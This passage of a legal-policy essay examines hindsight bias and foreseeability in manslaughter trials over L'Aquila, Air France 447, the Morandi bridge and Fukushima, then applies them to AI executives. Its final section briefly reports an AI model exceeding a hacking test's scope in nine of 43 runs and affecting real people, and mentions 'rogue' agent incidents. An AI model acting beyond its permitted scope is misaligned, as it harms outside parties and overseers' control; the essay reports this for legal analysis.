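The appeal judges measured the scientists against the seismology of 2009, by which their statements at the meeting were defensible. De Bernardinis went further, telling a television interviewer shortly before the meeting that the tremors were normal for the region and that there was no danger because they were releasing energy. Seismologists did not accept that reasoning. The statement was already unfounded when he made it, a week before the earthquake, so it can be faulted without hindsight. *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2016) discusses the final ruling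 as a case of negligence in informing the public.

"Hindsight" therefore fits Billi's view of what was prudent, in the first verdict, better than his view of whether the earthquake was predictable. *Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication* argues that a swarm raises the danger only slightly, so anyone willing to sleep indoors in L'Aquila in an ordinary week had good reason to keep doing so. If this is right, accurate advice would have been almost as reassuring as the advice people received, and many of the victims would have stayed in bed anyway. Going outdoors after every tremor seems obviously wise now, but it had protected nobody during the nine months of tremors before the earthquake.

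Billi's conviction also depended on how broadly he read the committee's duty. He required the experts to assess a general risk and speak carefully about it, which demanded much less foresight from them than expecting this earthquake would have. The Matsuyama court reasoned similarly when it convicted the head of the kindergarten over the missing life jackets. In May 2012, during the trial, Italy rewrote the law's definition of prediction to refer to "probable risk scenarios". Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction.

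### Air France Flight 447: a conviction based on earlier failures

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had partly blocked its three Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall without recognising it.

Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026) describes the probes' long record of trouble. In the mid-1990s Airbus warned in a technical note that ice crystals in storms near the equator could exceed the conditions for which the probes were certified. By late 1996 a more resistant probe had passed certification, and Airbus offered it as an option. Between February 2005 and March 2009 ten airlines told Airbus about unreliable airspeed readings caused by ice crystals at cruising height.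 Air France alone recorded nine incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of which set off stall warnings. The airline asked Airbus whether another type of probe would help. Airbus answered, correctly, that this type would probably do little against ice crystals, but did not mention that the more resistant probe would help.

Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but a higher court ordered a trial, and a Paris court acquitted both companies in April 2023. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. The court also published a list of their faults, shortened here.

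| Company | Fault | Main ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure | Earlier incidents in which three probes had failed |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure | The state of Flight 447 during its stall |
| Airbus | Grading the failure "major", not "hazardous" | A higher grade would have let the regulator order changes |
| Airbus | Slow and incomplete information to airlines | A known danger from ice crystals at high altitude |
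| Air France | Missing or unsuitable pilot training | The situation the crew of Flight 447 met |
| Air France | Poor use of its own crews' reports | Recurring incidents in 2008 and 2009 |

Most of the precautions that the Cour d'appel de Paris found missing were modest, such as telling airlines about the problem with the probes and preparing pilots for it. The court did not list a failure to replace the probes, although Fear of Landing presents Airbus's silence about the better probe as the basis of the conviction. A company needs much less evidence of danger to justify training pilots than the Tokyo judges demanded for shutting down a nuclear plant.

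The judges in Paris also had more evidence than those in the Japanese trials. JR West had never had a derailment on a curve, and TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave that nobody had seen at the plant. Air France's probes had failed repeatedly, in the same way, during the year before the crash. Since such failures were known to happen, the judges had to consider only how badly one could end.

The nine earlier incidents are weaker evidence of how likely such a failure was to end in a crash, because every crew had recovered. If each failure had a 10% chance of ending in a crash, the chance that all nine would end safely is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With a 1% chance per failure, it is about 91%. The nine safe landings favour the smaller danger but do not rule out the larger one. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", according to The Standard's *Air France,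 Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). People commonly talk this way once they know the outcome, and nine incidents are not enough to establish the claim. Still, pilots were losing their airspeed readings and hearing stall warnings at high altitude, which was reason enough for training.

The court grounded some faults better than others in what the companies knew before the crash. It dated the duty to display an explanatory message from the first incidents involving three probes, which is the kind of reasoning the ex ante standard requires. To justify requiring the stall procedure, it cited Flight 447's extreme nose-up angle to the airflow, its speed below 60 knots, and experts' view that the crew could still have recovered the aircraft at 35,000 feet. These facts help to show that the procedure might have saved the passengers, but not that Airbus should have introduced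 it before June 2009.

### Why the two French courts disagreed

In 2023 the lower court had also considered the companies negligent. Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) explains that the court acquitted them because their negligence had not been shown to have caused the crash. The court required an "indisputable" causal link, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports, and the pilots' own mistakes prevented one from being established. French investigators had concluded in 2012 that the startled crew mishandled the loss of speed data, but they also criticised gaps in training and unclear displays.

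The appeal court treated the pilots' mistakes as part of a chain of events that the companies had helped to set up, and held that each fault had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the deaths. The verdicts differed because the courts disagreed about causation, where using later knowledge is proper, and not because one court resisted hindsight more than the other. A defendant can be found at fault by an ex ante standard and still be acquitted, as happened in 2023.

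It also mattered that the defendants were companies, which Japan's Penal Code does not punish. A Japanese prosecutor would have had to find individuals who knew enough about the probes and had the power to act.

The conviction is not yet final. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, and Airbus stresses in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal.

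Fear of Landing objects for a different reason: the companies had disclosed much of the damaging information themselves, and prosecuting them may make the next manufacturer less willing to talk to accident investigators. Prosecution could do this harm whether or not the court judged foreseeability correctly. Maeda makes a related complaint, that a company does better at trial the less it investigates. An airline that never collected its pilots' reports would have left prosecutors with less evidence.

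### The Morandi bridge: a conviction still without published reasons

On 16 July 2026 a Genoa court convicted 32 people over the partial collapse of the Morandi bridge, a motorway viaduct in the city, which killed 43 people on 14 August 2018. The court found that Giovanni Castellucci, who had run the motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia, had neglected maintenance despite earlier warnings, and sentenced him to 12 years (Holmberg, 2026, in *Italy*). It sentenced Mauro Coletta, a former head of supervision at the transport ministry, to five years (TrasportoEuropa, 2026). Autostrade and its engineering subsidiary Spea had already left the trial through a 30-million-euro plea agreement.

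Dezeen's *Italy's former head of motorways sentenced to 12 years* summarises the prosecution's argument that Autostrade had maintained the bridge badly and delayed safety works. Blitz quotidiano reported that experts appointed by the court found defects dating from construction, and corrosion that they attributed to a lack of significant maintenance. The defence blamed a fatal design flaw, a supporting cable encased in concrete. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte Morandi*, Castellucci's lawyer said that nobody had ever reported a safety risk at the bridge.

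This evidence varies in what it can prove about the years before 2018. The experts examined wreckage, so their findings show the state of the bridge but not what managers had heard about it. Cater (2023) reports in *Former ASPI exec knew of Morandi bridge collapse risk* that a former Autostrade executive told the court in 2023 he had known of a risk of collapse. His testimony is important, especially because he was inside the company, but he gave it five years after the collapse. Repetti (2026) writes that everyone in Genoa knew about the viaduct's problems, including engineers, officials, journalists and ordinary residents. They may have, but people with hindsight bias would say the same thing, and only documents from before the collapse can settle whether they did. Plans for the delayed works could be the best evidence, because a company that plans repairs has already recognised some need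 for them. The plans would still have to show how urgent the repairs seemed.

Nobody can yet check how the judges handled this. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) reported that the court would file its written reasons within 90 days, but no account of them appears to have come out by early December 2026. Il Foglio's *The sentence handed down to Castellucci is harsh* (2026) singles out the link between the missing inspections and the collapse as the point the judges will have to explain. The defendants can also appeal at least twice (The New Daily, 2026), and at L'Aquila the first appeal court overturned six of the seven convictions.

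The case suggests one way a conviction can avoid the difficulty that defeated the JR West prosecution, which had to show that the presidents could have picked out one curve among two thousand. An operator has to inspect and maintain every bridge it runs. If Autostrade's managers neglected that duty, the prosecution does not need to prove that they could have picked out this bridge from the others, although it must still prove that proper maintenance would have kept it standing.

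### Risks that never reach a court

We can't tell whether courts convict too often or too rarely by counting these verdicts, because manslaughter prosecutions begin with deaths and so involve only people whose risks turned out badly. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, distinguish harming people from exposing them to a risk of harm, and give the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely. He took the same risk as a drunk driver who kills someone, but no court will try him for manslaughter.

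We can learn little from verdicts. Suppose that 1,000 careless managers each run a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and 1,000 careful ones each run a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over ten years, about ten careless managers and one careful manager will have a disaster. If all 11 are tried and the courts make no mistakes, they will convict the ten careless managers, or about 91% of the defendants. About 990 of the 1,000 careless managers, or 99%, will never be tried.

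If every risk were ten times smaller, the expected number of disasters would fall to one among the careless managers and 0.1 among the careful ones. The expected share of convictions would still be 91%, but 99.9% of the careless managers would not be tried. A researcher who saw only the verdicts could not tell the two situations apart. This model assumes perfect courts, so the problem remains even if judges have no hindsight bias.

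Air France pilots lacked the same training during the nine earlier incidents, but those flights landed and nobody died, so no manslaughter charge could follow. Prosecutors pursue only some of the cases that do involve deaths, and the trials that become known abroad are even less representative. L'Aquila attracted attention because the conviction of scientists seemed shocking. If an Italian official had reassured a town and the earthquake swarm had then died away, there would be no judgment to study.

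To estimate how often people get away with unreasonable risks, researchers would have to start from the decisions, including those that ended well. Inspection records and reports of near-accidents can help. Japan's transport ministry did something close to this when it had railways test their curves after the Amagasaki crash. The results do not show how many managers had been careless, because the tests did not cover what each manager could have known.

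## Does an accurate ex ante test let rare catastrophic risks go unpunished?

Careless managers usually escape trial because nothing goes wrong while they are in charge. If the danger is rare enough, even those whose luck runs out may go free, because a court that correctly reconstructs the earlier position will find that disaster looked very unlikely. The argument has four steps:

1. Prosecutors can charge professional negligence only after someone has died or been injured.
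2. A catastrophe with a tiny yearly chance will probably not happen during any one executive's career.
3. If it does happen, an unbiased court will see how improbable it was beforehand and acquit.
4. An executive who runs such a risk therefore has almost nothing to fear from the criminal law, even if the risk was not worth running.

The improbability of a disaster is not enough to justify an acquittal, because a small probability doesn't make it reasonable to do nothing if the possible harm is large enough.

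### The Hand formula and a vast harm

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this trade-off as a formula. As Kamin and Rachlinski quote it, liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the injury, L, multiplied by its probability, P:

B < P × L

P must be the probability the defendant should have assigned to the accident before it happened. This formula produced the 10% threshold in the drawbridge experiment. If a flood there would have cost $1 billion instead of $1 million, the same operator would have been worth hiring once the chance of a flood exceeded 1 in 10,000.

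In the shareholders' suit over Fukushima, the court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen (Courts of Japan, 2022), which gives a rough value of L for a nuclear accident. The table shows that sum multiplied by three yearly probabilities.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm per year | Expected harm over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.3 billion yen | 266 billion yen |
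| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 billion yen | 26.6 billion yen |
| 1 in 100,000 | 133 million yen | 2.7 billion yen |

These figures are the most a precaution would be worth if it removed the whole risk, with no discount for future years. They count only what the accident cost TEPCO, so the full harm was probably greater. Using the shareholders' claim on appeal, 23.4 trillion yen in the later judgment from the Courts of Japan, would raise every figure by about three quarters.

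Suppose that watertight doors and seals cost 1 billion yen and halve the risk for 20 years. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, they prevent about 13 billion yen of expected harm, so leaving them out is clearly negligent under the formula. Even at 1 in 100,000, they are barely worth buying. The breakwater that engineers described to Muto in July 2008 is a harder case because it would have cost far more and they expected it to lower the water only slightly.

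A shutdown does much worse under the Hand formula. At the fuel prices used in the shareholders' appeal, replacing a billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity with thermal power costs an extra 6.3 to 10.8 billion yen. A one-gigawatt reactor running continuously generates that much electricity in about six weeks. At an annual probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is only 1.33 billion yen a year. Unless the true harm was many times the award, the formula supports the criminal courts' refusal to require a shutdown lasting years. It also suggests that a prosecutor would have done better to concentrate on cheaper measures, if there had been proof that they would have worked.

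Japanese criminal courts do not use Hand's formula. The TEPCO judges weighed the burden of the precaution, demanding firmer grounds for a shutdown than for lesser measures, but they gave much less weight to the size of the harm. According to the Tokyo High Court's summary, the trial judges accepted that a nuclear accident could do enormous damage. However, they warned that overemphasising this would force operators to prepare for every conceivable tsunami, and no plant could then run even though the law allowed plants to operate. The High Court itself asked whether the information showed a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. The answer to that question, by itself, does not depend on how much harm the wave would cause.

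The trial judges had a point, because a court that multiplies a guessed probability by a vast harm can justify almost any precaution, and a defendant can't know in advance which guess the court will choose. The formula is useful only if there is some evidence for the probability. TEPCO did have estimates of it, though they were poor.

### The tsunami probabilities in the TEPCO record

In December 2004 TEPCO's affiliate estimated that the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at reactors 1 to 4 was slightly below 1 in 100,000. The analysts had given equal weight to the two rival views of where tsunami earthquakes can happen.

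At a briefing in June 2008, the engineers showed Muto a different estimate, for reactor 6. It used the seismologists' average weight of 0.6 for the view that such earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, and put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The analysis delivered on 28 March 2011, after the disaster, gave a figure slightly below 1 in 10,000 for reactor 4. TEPCO's civil engineers may have received preliminary results in late 2010, but the High Court found no proof of this and no sign that the executives had seen them.

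The court compared the 2004 estimate with targets that a committee of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had proposed in April 2006. The targets were about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core and 1 in 100,000 a year for failure of the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in.

| Estimate for a wave above 10 metres | Share of the core damage target | Share of the containment target |
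|---|---|---|
| 2004, reactors 1 to 4 | Just under 10% | Just under 100% |
| Shown to Muto in June 2008, reactor 6 | 10% to 100% | 100% to 1,000% |
| Delivered after the disaster, reactor 4 | Just under 100% | Just under 1,000% |

The comparison assumes that any wave above 10 metres would damage a core and breach the containment. The judges accepted that this might well be true, because designers had relied on keeping the sea off the site. They concluded that the 2004 figure was slightly below both targets and therefore broadly tolerable.

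That conclusion is too reassuring, because a reactor's containment can fail for many reasons, and on the 2004 figure tsunamis alone accounted for nearly all the risk of failure that the target allowed. That left almost no room for earthquakes, fires and faulty equipment. The range that Muto saw started at the containment target and went higher. The risk to reactor 6 itself was lower, since its main buildings stood at 13 metres and the chance of a wave above that height was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Reactors 1 to 4 stood three metres lower.

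A plant can also meet a target and still lack a cheap improvement worth making, such as a door that any sensible operator would fit. The targets set a level of risk that a regulator might tolerate, while Hand's formula compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent.

The estimates themselves don't deserve much trust. The Long-Term Evaluation estimated that a tsunami earthquake would strike any particular 200-kilometre stretch of the trench about once in 530 years. That rate is nearly 200 times the 2004 estimate for a wave above 10 metres. Part of the gap arises because the analysts gave the Headquarters' view only half the weight, and because many such earthquakes would presumably send a smaller wave to the plant. But if someone took the 530-year figure at face value and assumed that every such earthquake would flood the reactors, the expected harm would be about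 25 billion yen a year, enough to justify very expensive works.

The High Court called the method behind the 2004 estimate immature, yet counted the result in the executives' favour. That is defensible in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove the danger. But an estimate of 1 in 100,000 from an immature method gives little reassurance to an operator deciding what to build. The true risk could be lower or higher than the estimate, and underestimating it matters far more when the harm is vast.

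### Ten quiet years

At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability that an executive serves ten years without the disaster is

(1 − 0.0001)^10 ≈ 99.9%

If a court were certain to convict and to impose the five years in prison that the designated attorneys requested, the average punishment for running the risk for ten years would be 0.1% of five years, or less than two days. If the chance of conviction were one half, it would be less than one day. People don't weigh prison and disgrace exactly this way, and some executives may fear even a remote chance of trial. But putting off a sea wall is certain to save money this year.

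The calculation also shows that hindsight bias can do little for deterrence. If the bias doubled the chance of conviction after a disaster, from 50% to 100%, the average punishment would rise by about a day. Deterrence is weak mostly because disasters are rare, and harsher judgment of the few executives who have one cannot make up for that.

### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

A disaster can be good evidence of how dangerous something was. Wittlin separates this use of an outcome from its use to prove that somebody decided badly. Her opening example, the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*, shows the difference. A police officer shot a driver who, he said, had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. In 1988 most of the appeal judges thought this irrelevant, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help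 a jury decide what sort of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

The dissenters' argument depends on a dispute about what the officer saw. If a film had shown the movement clearly, the empty coat would have added very little. In the TEPCO case there was no dispute that the company had built no defences against a 15.7-metre wave, so the tsunami could not help to prove that, though it could still be some evidence of the risk.

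In the earlier example, engineers disagree about the geology of a coast. Suppose both risks are ten times smaller, so that the engineers consider a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 to be 90% likely and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 to be 10% likely. One wave in the first year would still raise the probability of the higher risk to about 92%, while a decade without a wave would lower it only from 10% to 9.9%. An industry can therefore operate for a generation without learning that its pessimists were right, and then learn it from a single disaster.

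The wave shows what the risk probably was but not what the accused could have known, so a court still has to judge them on the 10% figure.

The same example is also a warning to the defence. Before any wave comes, the pessimistic view already accounts for 92% of the combined risk (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, out of a total of 0.000109). An executive who dismisses that view as a minority opinion therefore leaves out nearly all the risk, as anyone could have worked out at the time. A court can make a similar mistake if it asks only whether the alarming theory was well supported. Under Hand's formula, it should ask how much risk there was after giving the theory the weight it deserved.

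### Can hindsight bias make up for weak deterrence?

If the law punishes too few of the people who run unreasonable risks, a tendency to convict more of those who reach court might seem useful. Peters makes a related suggestion about compensation claims, and notes that researchers have not tested whether foresight or hindsight estimates are closer to the truth. If people habitually underestimate danger beforehand, hindsight estimates could be more accurate and create better incentives. Using them would still hold defendants to a standard that a reasonable person in their position would not have recognised.

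Whether hindsight bias encourages care depends on how it changes conviction rates for both careful and careless defendants. Suppose a careless executive has a 1% chance of a disaster while in office and a careful one has 0.1%. If courts convict half of the careless defendants and none of the careful ones, carelessness adds 0.5 percentage points to an executive's chance of conviction. If hindsight bias raises the conviction rates to 80% and 30%, carelessness adds 0.77 points (0.80 − 0.03), so the incentive to take care is stronger. But if courts were already convicting every careless defendant, raising the rate for careful ones from zero to 30% would slightly weaken the incentive, from 1 point to 0.97.

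Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that judges are irrational. He argues that even sound inferences from an accident push a court's view of the defendant's conduct in one direction and distort the incentive to comply. He would have courts disregard the outcome in most cases, with two exceptions. The first is where outcomes can count for the defendant as well as against, which hardly applies to a manslaughter court because it sees only bad outcomes. The second is where the law gives people too little reason to comply, which does fit rare catastrophes.

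The argument that hindsight bias is useful has some merit, but not enough to justify the bias in a criminal court. In the example, the stronger incentive requires courts to convict three in ten of the careful executives they try. Fining a company may be tolerable as a crude way to improve incentives, but imprisoning someone who took reasonable care is not, however much it improves deterrence.

Peters also expects biased verdicts to make people spend more on preventing accidents than the foreseeable danger warrants, though he adds that an extreme bias might not. If extra care cannot protect a company from liability, it may take only ordinary care and treat damages as a cost of business. An executive can't treat prison that way. He might refuse the job or insist on guarding against every hazard anyone has mentioned, because he cannot know which of them a court will later find obvious.

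Hindsight bias probably does the most damage by strengthening the incentive that troubles Maeda, which is for companies not to investigate risks. It makes an old warning look clearer than it was, so commissioning a study creates more legal risk for the people who receive it. Investigators can learn about a danger from the accidents themselves when these are frequent, but studies may be the only source of information when accidents are rare.

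### Strict liability when forecasts disagree

Strict liability, which Japan already applies to nuclear operators, gives a company a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than the precaution.

Strict liability works only as well as the company estimates the danger. Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, studies injurers and victims who honestly believe in different probabilities of harm. He finds that the level of precaution depends on the injurer's belief under strict liability and on the victim's belief under negligence. If the injurer sees less danger than the victim does, the best rule in his model is strict liability with damages greater than the harm.

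TEPCO's position resembled this, since its engineers doubted an evaluation that others took seriously. An operator that believes the yearly chance of an accident costing 13.321 trillion yen is 1 in 100,000 will count it as an expected loss of 133 million yen a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would count ten times as much. A court would have to raise the threatened damages to about 133 trillion yen to close that gap, and no power company could pay that. TEPCO could not manage even the actual bill without the state's help. Strict liability gets victims compensated, but it deters much less once the harm exceeds everything the company owns.

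### Offences of creating danger

The law can punish risky conduct before it causes harm. Pelled begins with speed, drivers' alcohol levels and factory emissions, for which a legislator sets limits and the authorities punish people who exceed them. The police can fine a speeding driver who gets home safely, and nobody has to estimate after a crash how foreseeable it was.

When disasters are rare, punishing people for creating the danger can catch far more breaches than waiting for a disaster. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of catching a breach, they will catch about 65% of breaches that last ten years. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would expose only 0.1% of them. The penalty for creating the danger can therefore be much smaller than the sentence for manslaughter and still deter more.

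The danger is hard to define. A speed limit is a fixed number, but in 2008 experts disagreed about whether a great tsunami off Fukushima was possible. If a regulator had required protection against any wave with an estimated yearly chance above 1 in 100,000, operators would have disputed the estimate. A vaguer offence, such as exposing the public to serious danger, would send the dispute back to the courts and might come close to punishing mere unease. Offences of this kind are better suited to dangers an inspector can check, such as a missing brake or an overdue repair, than to disputed forecasts.

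### Justice Kusano and the duty to report

When the Supreme Court of Japan ended the TEPCO prosecution in March 2025, Justice Koichi Kusano added an opinion outlining an approach that avoids the disputed forecast. He agreed that the executives could not have ordered a shutdown on their own authority without stronger evidence, because they would have had to justify it to the company's stakeholders. But under the Electricity Business Act, the economy minister could order an operator to repair, alter or temporarily stop using a plant that did not meet technical standards.

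Kusano thought the executives' urgent task was therefore to tell the state what TEPCO had learned. He gave three reasons. The Long-Term Evaluation came from an official body of experts and carried weight even though many disagreed with it. The regulator had told TEPCO to reassess its plants under the 2006 guidelines and report the results. A 15.7-metre wave could have done great damage to the site. TEPCO received the calculation by April 2008 but didn't report it until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Kusano called this delay of more than two years and ten months a failure to carry out a duty to report promptly.

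He then explained how a prompt report might have prevented the deaths. Every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every 13 months. If the minister had ordered defences against the calculated wave, no inspection could have ended until they were complete. All the reactors whose main buildings stood on the threatened ground would have stopped within 13 months of the order and stayed off. An order as late as early February 2010 would have been soon enough. The defences would not have been ready by March 2011, but on this theory, reactors that had already stopped might have survived the loss of power without the same harm.

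The theory is attractive because it required little of the executives. They had to pass on a document, but they did not have to believe a tsunami was coming, choose between rival seismologists or close a power station. A court could decide whether they should have passed it on from what was in TEPCO's files in 2008, with little need to estimate how likely a tsunami had seemed. If a modest duty requires only modest grounds for expecting harm, a warning could justify a report even if it was too weak to justify a shutdown.

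Kusano said only that there might have been room to argue that the failure to report was a crime. He wrote that the question of whether the state would have issued an order without delay needed careful examination, including whether it ought to have done so. The charge did not cover the failure to report, and in his view the lower courts were not wrong to leave it out or to decide against asking the attorneys to change their case.

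The High Court found that the official examining TEPCO's safety review did not think the Long-Term Evaluation belonged in it, so the regulator might well have read the report and done nothing. In that case, the silence caused no deaths. If a court says that the regulator should have acted, it has to judge what officials could foresee, and that judgment is also open to hindsight bias.

There are two further legal difficulties. The High Court described the safety review as voluntary for operators and outside the formal system of regulation, so it is less certain that TEPCO had a legal duty to report each calculation, although the regulator had asked for the results. Kusano also did not explain how the executives could foresee deaths well enough to be guilty of professional negligence if they did not see a great wave as a realistic possibility. A lighter duty may require less foresight, but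 the Court has not said how much less. Any charge would also have to start from the date each man learned of the calculation, which for Muto was June 2008.

Prosecuting the failure to report as professional negligence would not solve the original problem, because that charge still requires a victim. A separate offence of failing to report would not require one. It would need a clear rule about which findings to report, so that regulators weren't overwhelmed with speculative studies, and a duty to investigate, so that companies couldn't avoid liability by never ordering a calculation. With those in place, prosecutors could act on the omission alone. If the law had allowed TEPCO 60 days to report, the company would have been in breach by the end of June 2008, when nobody knew whether the wave would come.

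## What this means for people who accept catastrophic AI risks

As of early December 2026, no criminal court appears to have tried an AI executive for negligently causing mass harm. Guessing how such a trial would go means extending the reasoning of other cases, such as the acquittals of the JR West and TEPCO executives, to facts no judge has considered.

The closest criminal matter is in Florida, where prosecutors opened an investigation of OpenAI in spring 2026 after reading the conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a state law that makes anyone who aids or counsels a crime as responsible as the person who commits it. That law concerns help with a particular crime, so it would not obviously cover an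 executive who accepted a small risk of a disaster that nobody at the company wanted.

Other prosecutions are even less similar. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two former executives of an AI education company with defrauding investors and lenders (Debevoise, *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives*, 2026). In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two chatbot developers in an obscenity case, which ComplexDiscovery described as under appeal. California prosecutors charged the driver of a Tesla after it ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and two people died (Krisher and Dazio, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*, 2022).

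An American prosecutor might also have to prove more than negligence. In an article reposted on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker says criminal liability depends mainly on whether the developer intended the AI to assist wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks. There may be no basis for a criminal charge if the misuse was unforeseeable and the developer had taken reasonable precautions. In Canada, the technology law clinic CIPPIC concludes from workplace safety cases that a negligent company could be criminally liable for a death its AI caused, though prosecutors might hesitate for fear of harming innovation.

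### The reasons for acquittal, applied to a model release

Suppose an AI company's analysts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new model will lead to a disaster that kills a million people, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. A senior executive reads the estimate and approves the release, and the disaster happens. She can't say that she was unaware of the possibility. A court would have to decide whether the grounds for expecting the disaster were strong enough to oblige her to hold the model back. A defence lawyer would argue that 1 in 10,000 is well below the "realistic possibility" that the Tokyo High Court looked for in the TEPCO case.

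The JR West presidents were helped by the lack of any law requiring an automatic train stop on curves. Our imagined executive could make a similar argument, because California requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk but lets them choose how much risk to accept. But ignoring her company's own framework would count against her. The company set that standard before the disaster, so a court could check whether she met it without estimating how dangerous the model had looked. This check would be much less useful if the framework were vague.

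Common industry practice would protect her less than it protected the railway. AI testing practices changed within weeks in 2026. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A court that excludes hindsight should not treat the new practice as proof that the old one was careless. But the old practice is also weak evidence of care, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they may have copied one another. In the JR West case, the judges could compare more than a hundred railways.

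The dispute over forecasts helped TEPCO's executives more than anything else. The Japanese courts gave weight to whether experts and public bodies had generally accepted the warning. Recent forecasting suggests this would be a poor test for AI, because a legal standard tied to expert consensus would repeat the experts' underestimates of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) were furthest off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of those problems in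 September 2026.

Todd compares results with forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, so his comparison avoids the memory distortions that Fischhoff and Beyth found. But it covers only one period of unusually fast progress, and it measures what models can do, not how much harm they cause. Experts could have underestimated the models' abilities and still have judged the chance of a catastrophe correctly, or even overestimated it.

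The leaders of AI companies, who might one day be defendants, did comparatively well in Todd's scoring and were only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress. An executive who publicly predicted what most experts doubted could hardly rely on those doubts at her trial. Florida's lawyers already use such statements in a civil suit that asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes their argument that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" this request. But a general remark that AI could be dangerous shows little more than unease, which is not enough for Japanese courts. And if prosecutors treat every public warning as a confession, executives will have a reason to stop giving warnings.

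An executive's defense that she had delegated the risk assessment would depend on who approved the model's release. The Tokyo judges accepted that Muto could leave the first assessment of the tsunami to the responsible department. An executive who personally signs off a model after reading its risk assessment is in a weaker position than a railway president who never saw a list of curves. She could still say that she relied on her testers or an outside firm, but only until she had reason to doubt them.

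A company may also try to excuse itself by blaming a "rogue" AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. They want inquiries to examine the design environment and management's decisions, which is also where evidence of negligence would be. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of OpenAI's 2026 incidents would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The substitution shows that the acts would be crimes if a person had committed them, but not what any executive knew. The Florida subpoena is more useful for establishing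 what executives knew, because it seeks OpenAI's policies on threats of violence, with the date of every change, and charts of its managers on three dates up to the day of the shooting.

The cost of stopping mattered in the TEPCO case because the company had a duty to supply electricity. Postponing a new model is usually less drastic, since customers can keep using the old one. Suppose another month of testing would cost the company $500 million and halve the 1 in 10,000 danger. If a court valued each of the million lives at $10 million, close to the figures that American agencies use, the expected harm prevented would be

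0.5 × 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $500 million

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the delay would be worth exactly what it cost. At 1 in 1,000 it would be worth ten times its cost, and at 1 in 100,000 only a tenth. A prosecutor who relied on Hand's formula would therefore need good evidence for a probability that nobody can measure well. It would be easier to show that the company should have taken a cheap precaution, such as checking that a supposedly offline test was offline. The prosecutor would then have to prove that this precaution would have prevented the deaths.

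### A danger that the company creates and tests

TEPCO chose to run a nuclear plant beside the sea, but it did not cause the tsunami, and it had to estimate the danger from about 400 years of records. An AI company trains the model that causes the harm, decides which tests to run, and can run them thousands of times before release. Because the ex ante standard covers what the accused could have known, this control should widen the range of dangers a court expects a developer to discover.

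The company also often has the best evidence. Outsiders can't inspect the model as closely, and may not learn of a worrying test result unless the company publishes it. Sanchirico's argument for treating an accident as evidence of what the defendant knew is therefore stronger in a case against an AI company than in one about public earthquake science, at least until prosecutors obtain the test results.

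Developers' own risk assessments could count as warnings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its reports on earlier models had already described two of the problems behind its 2026 incidents.

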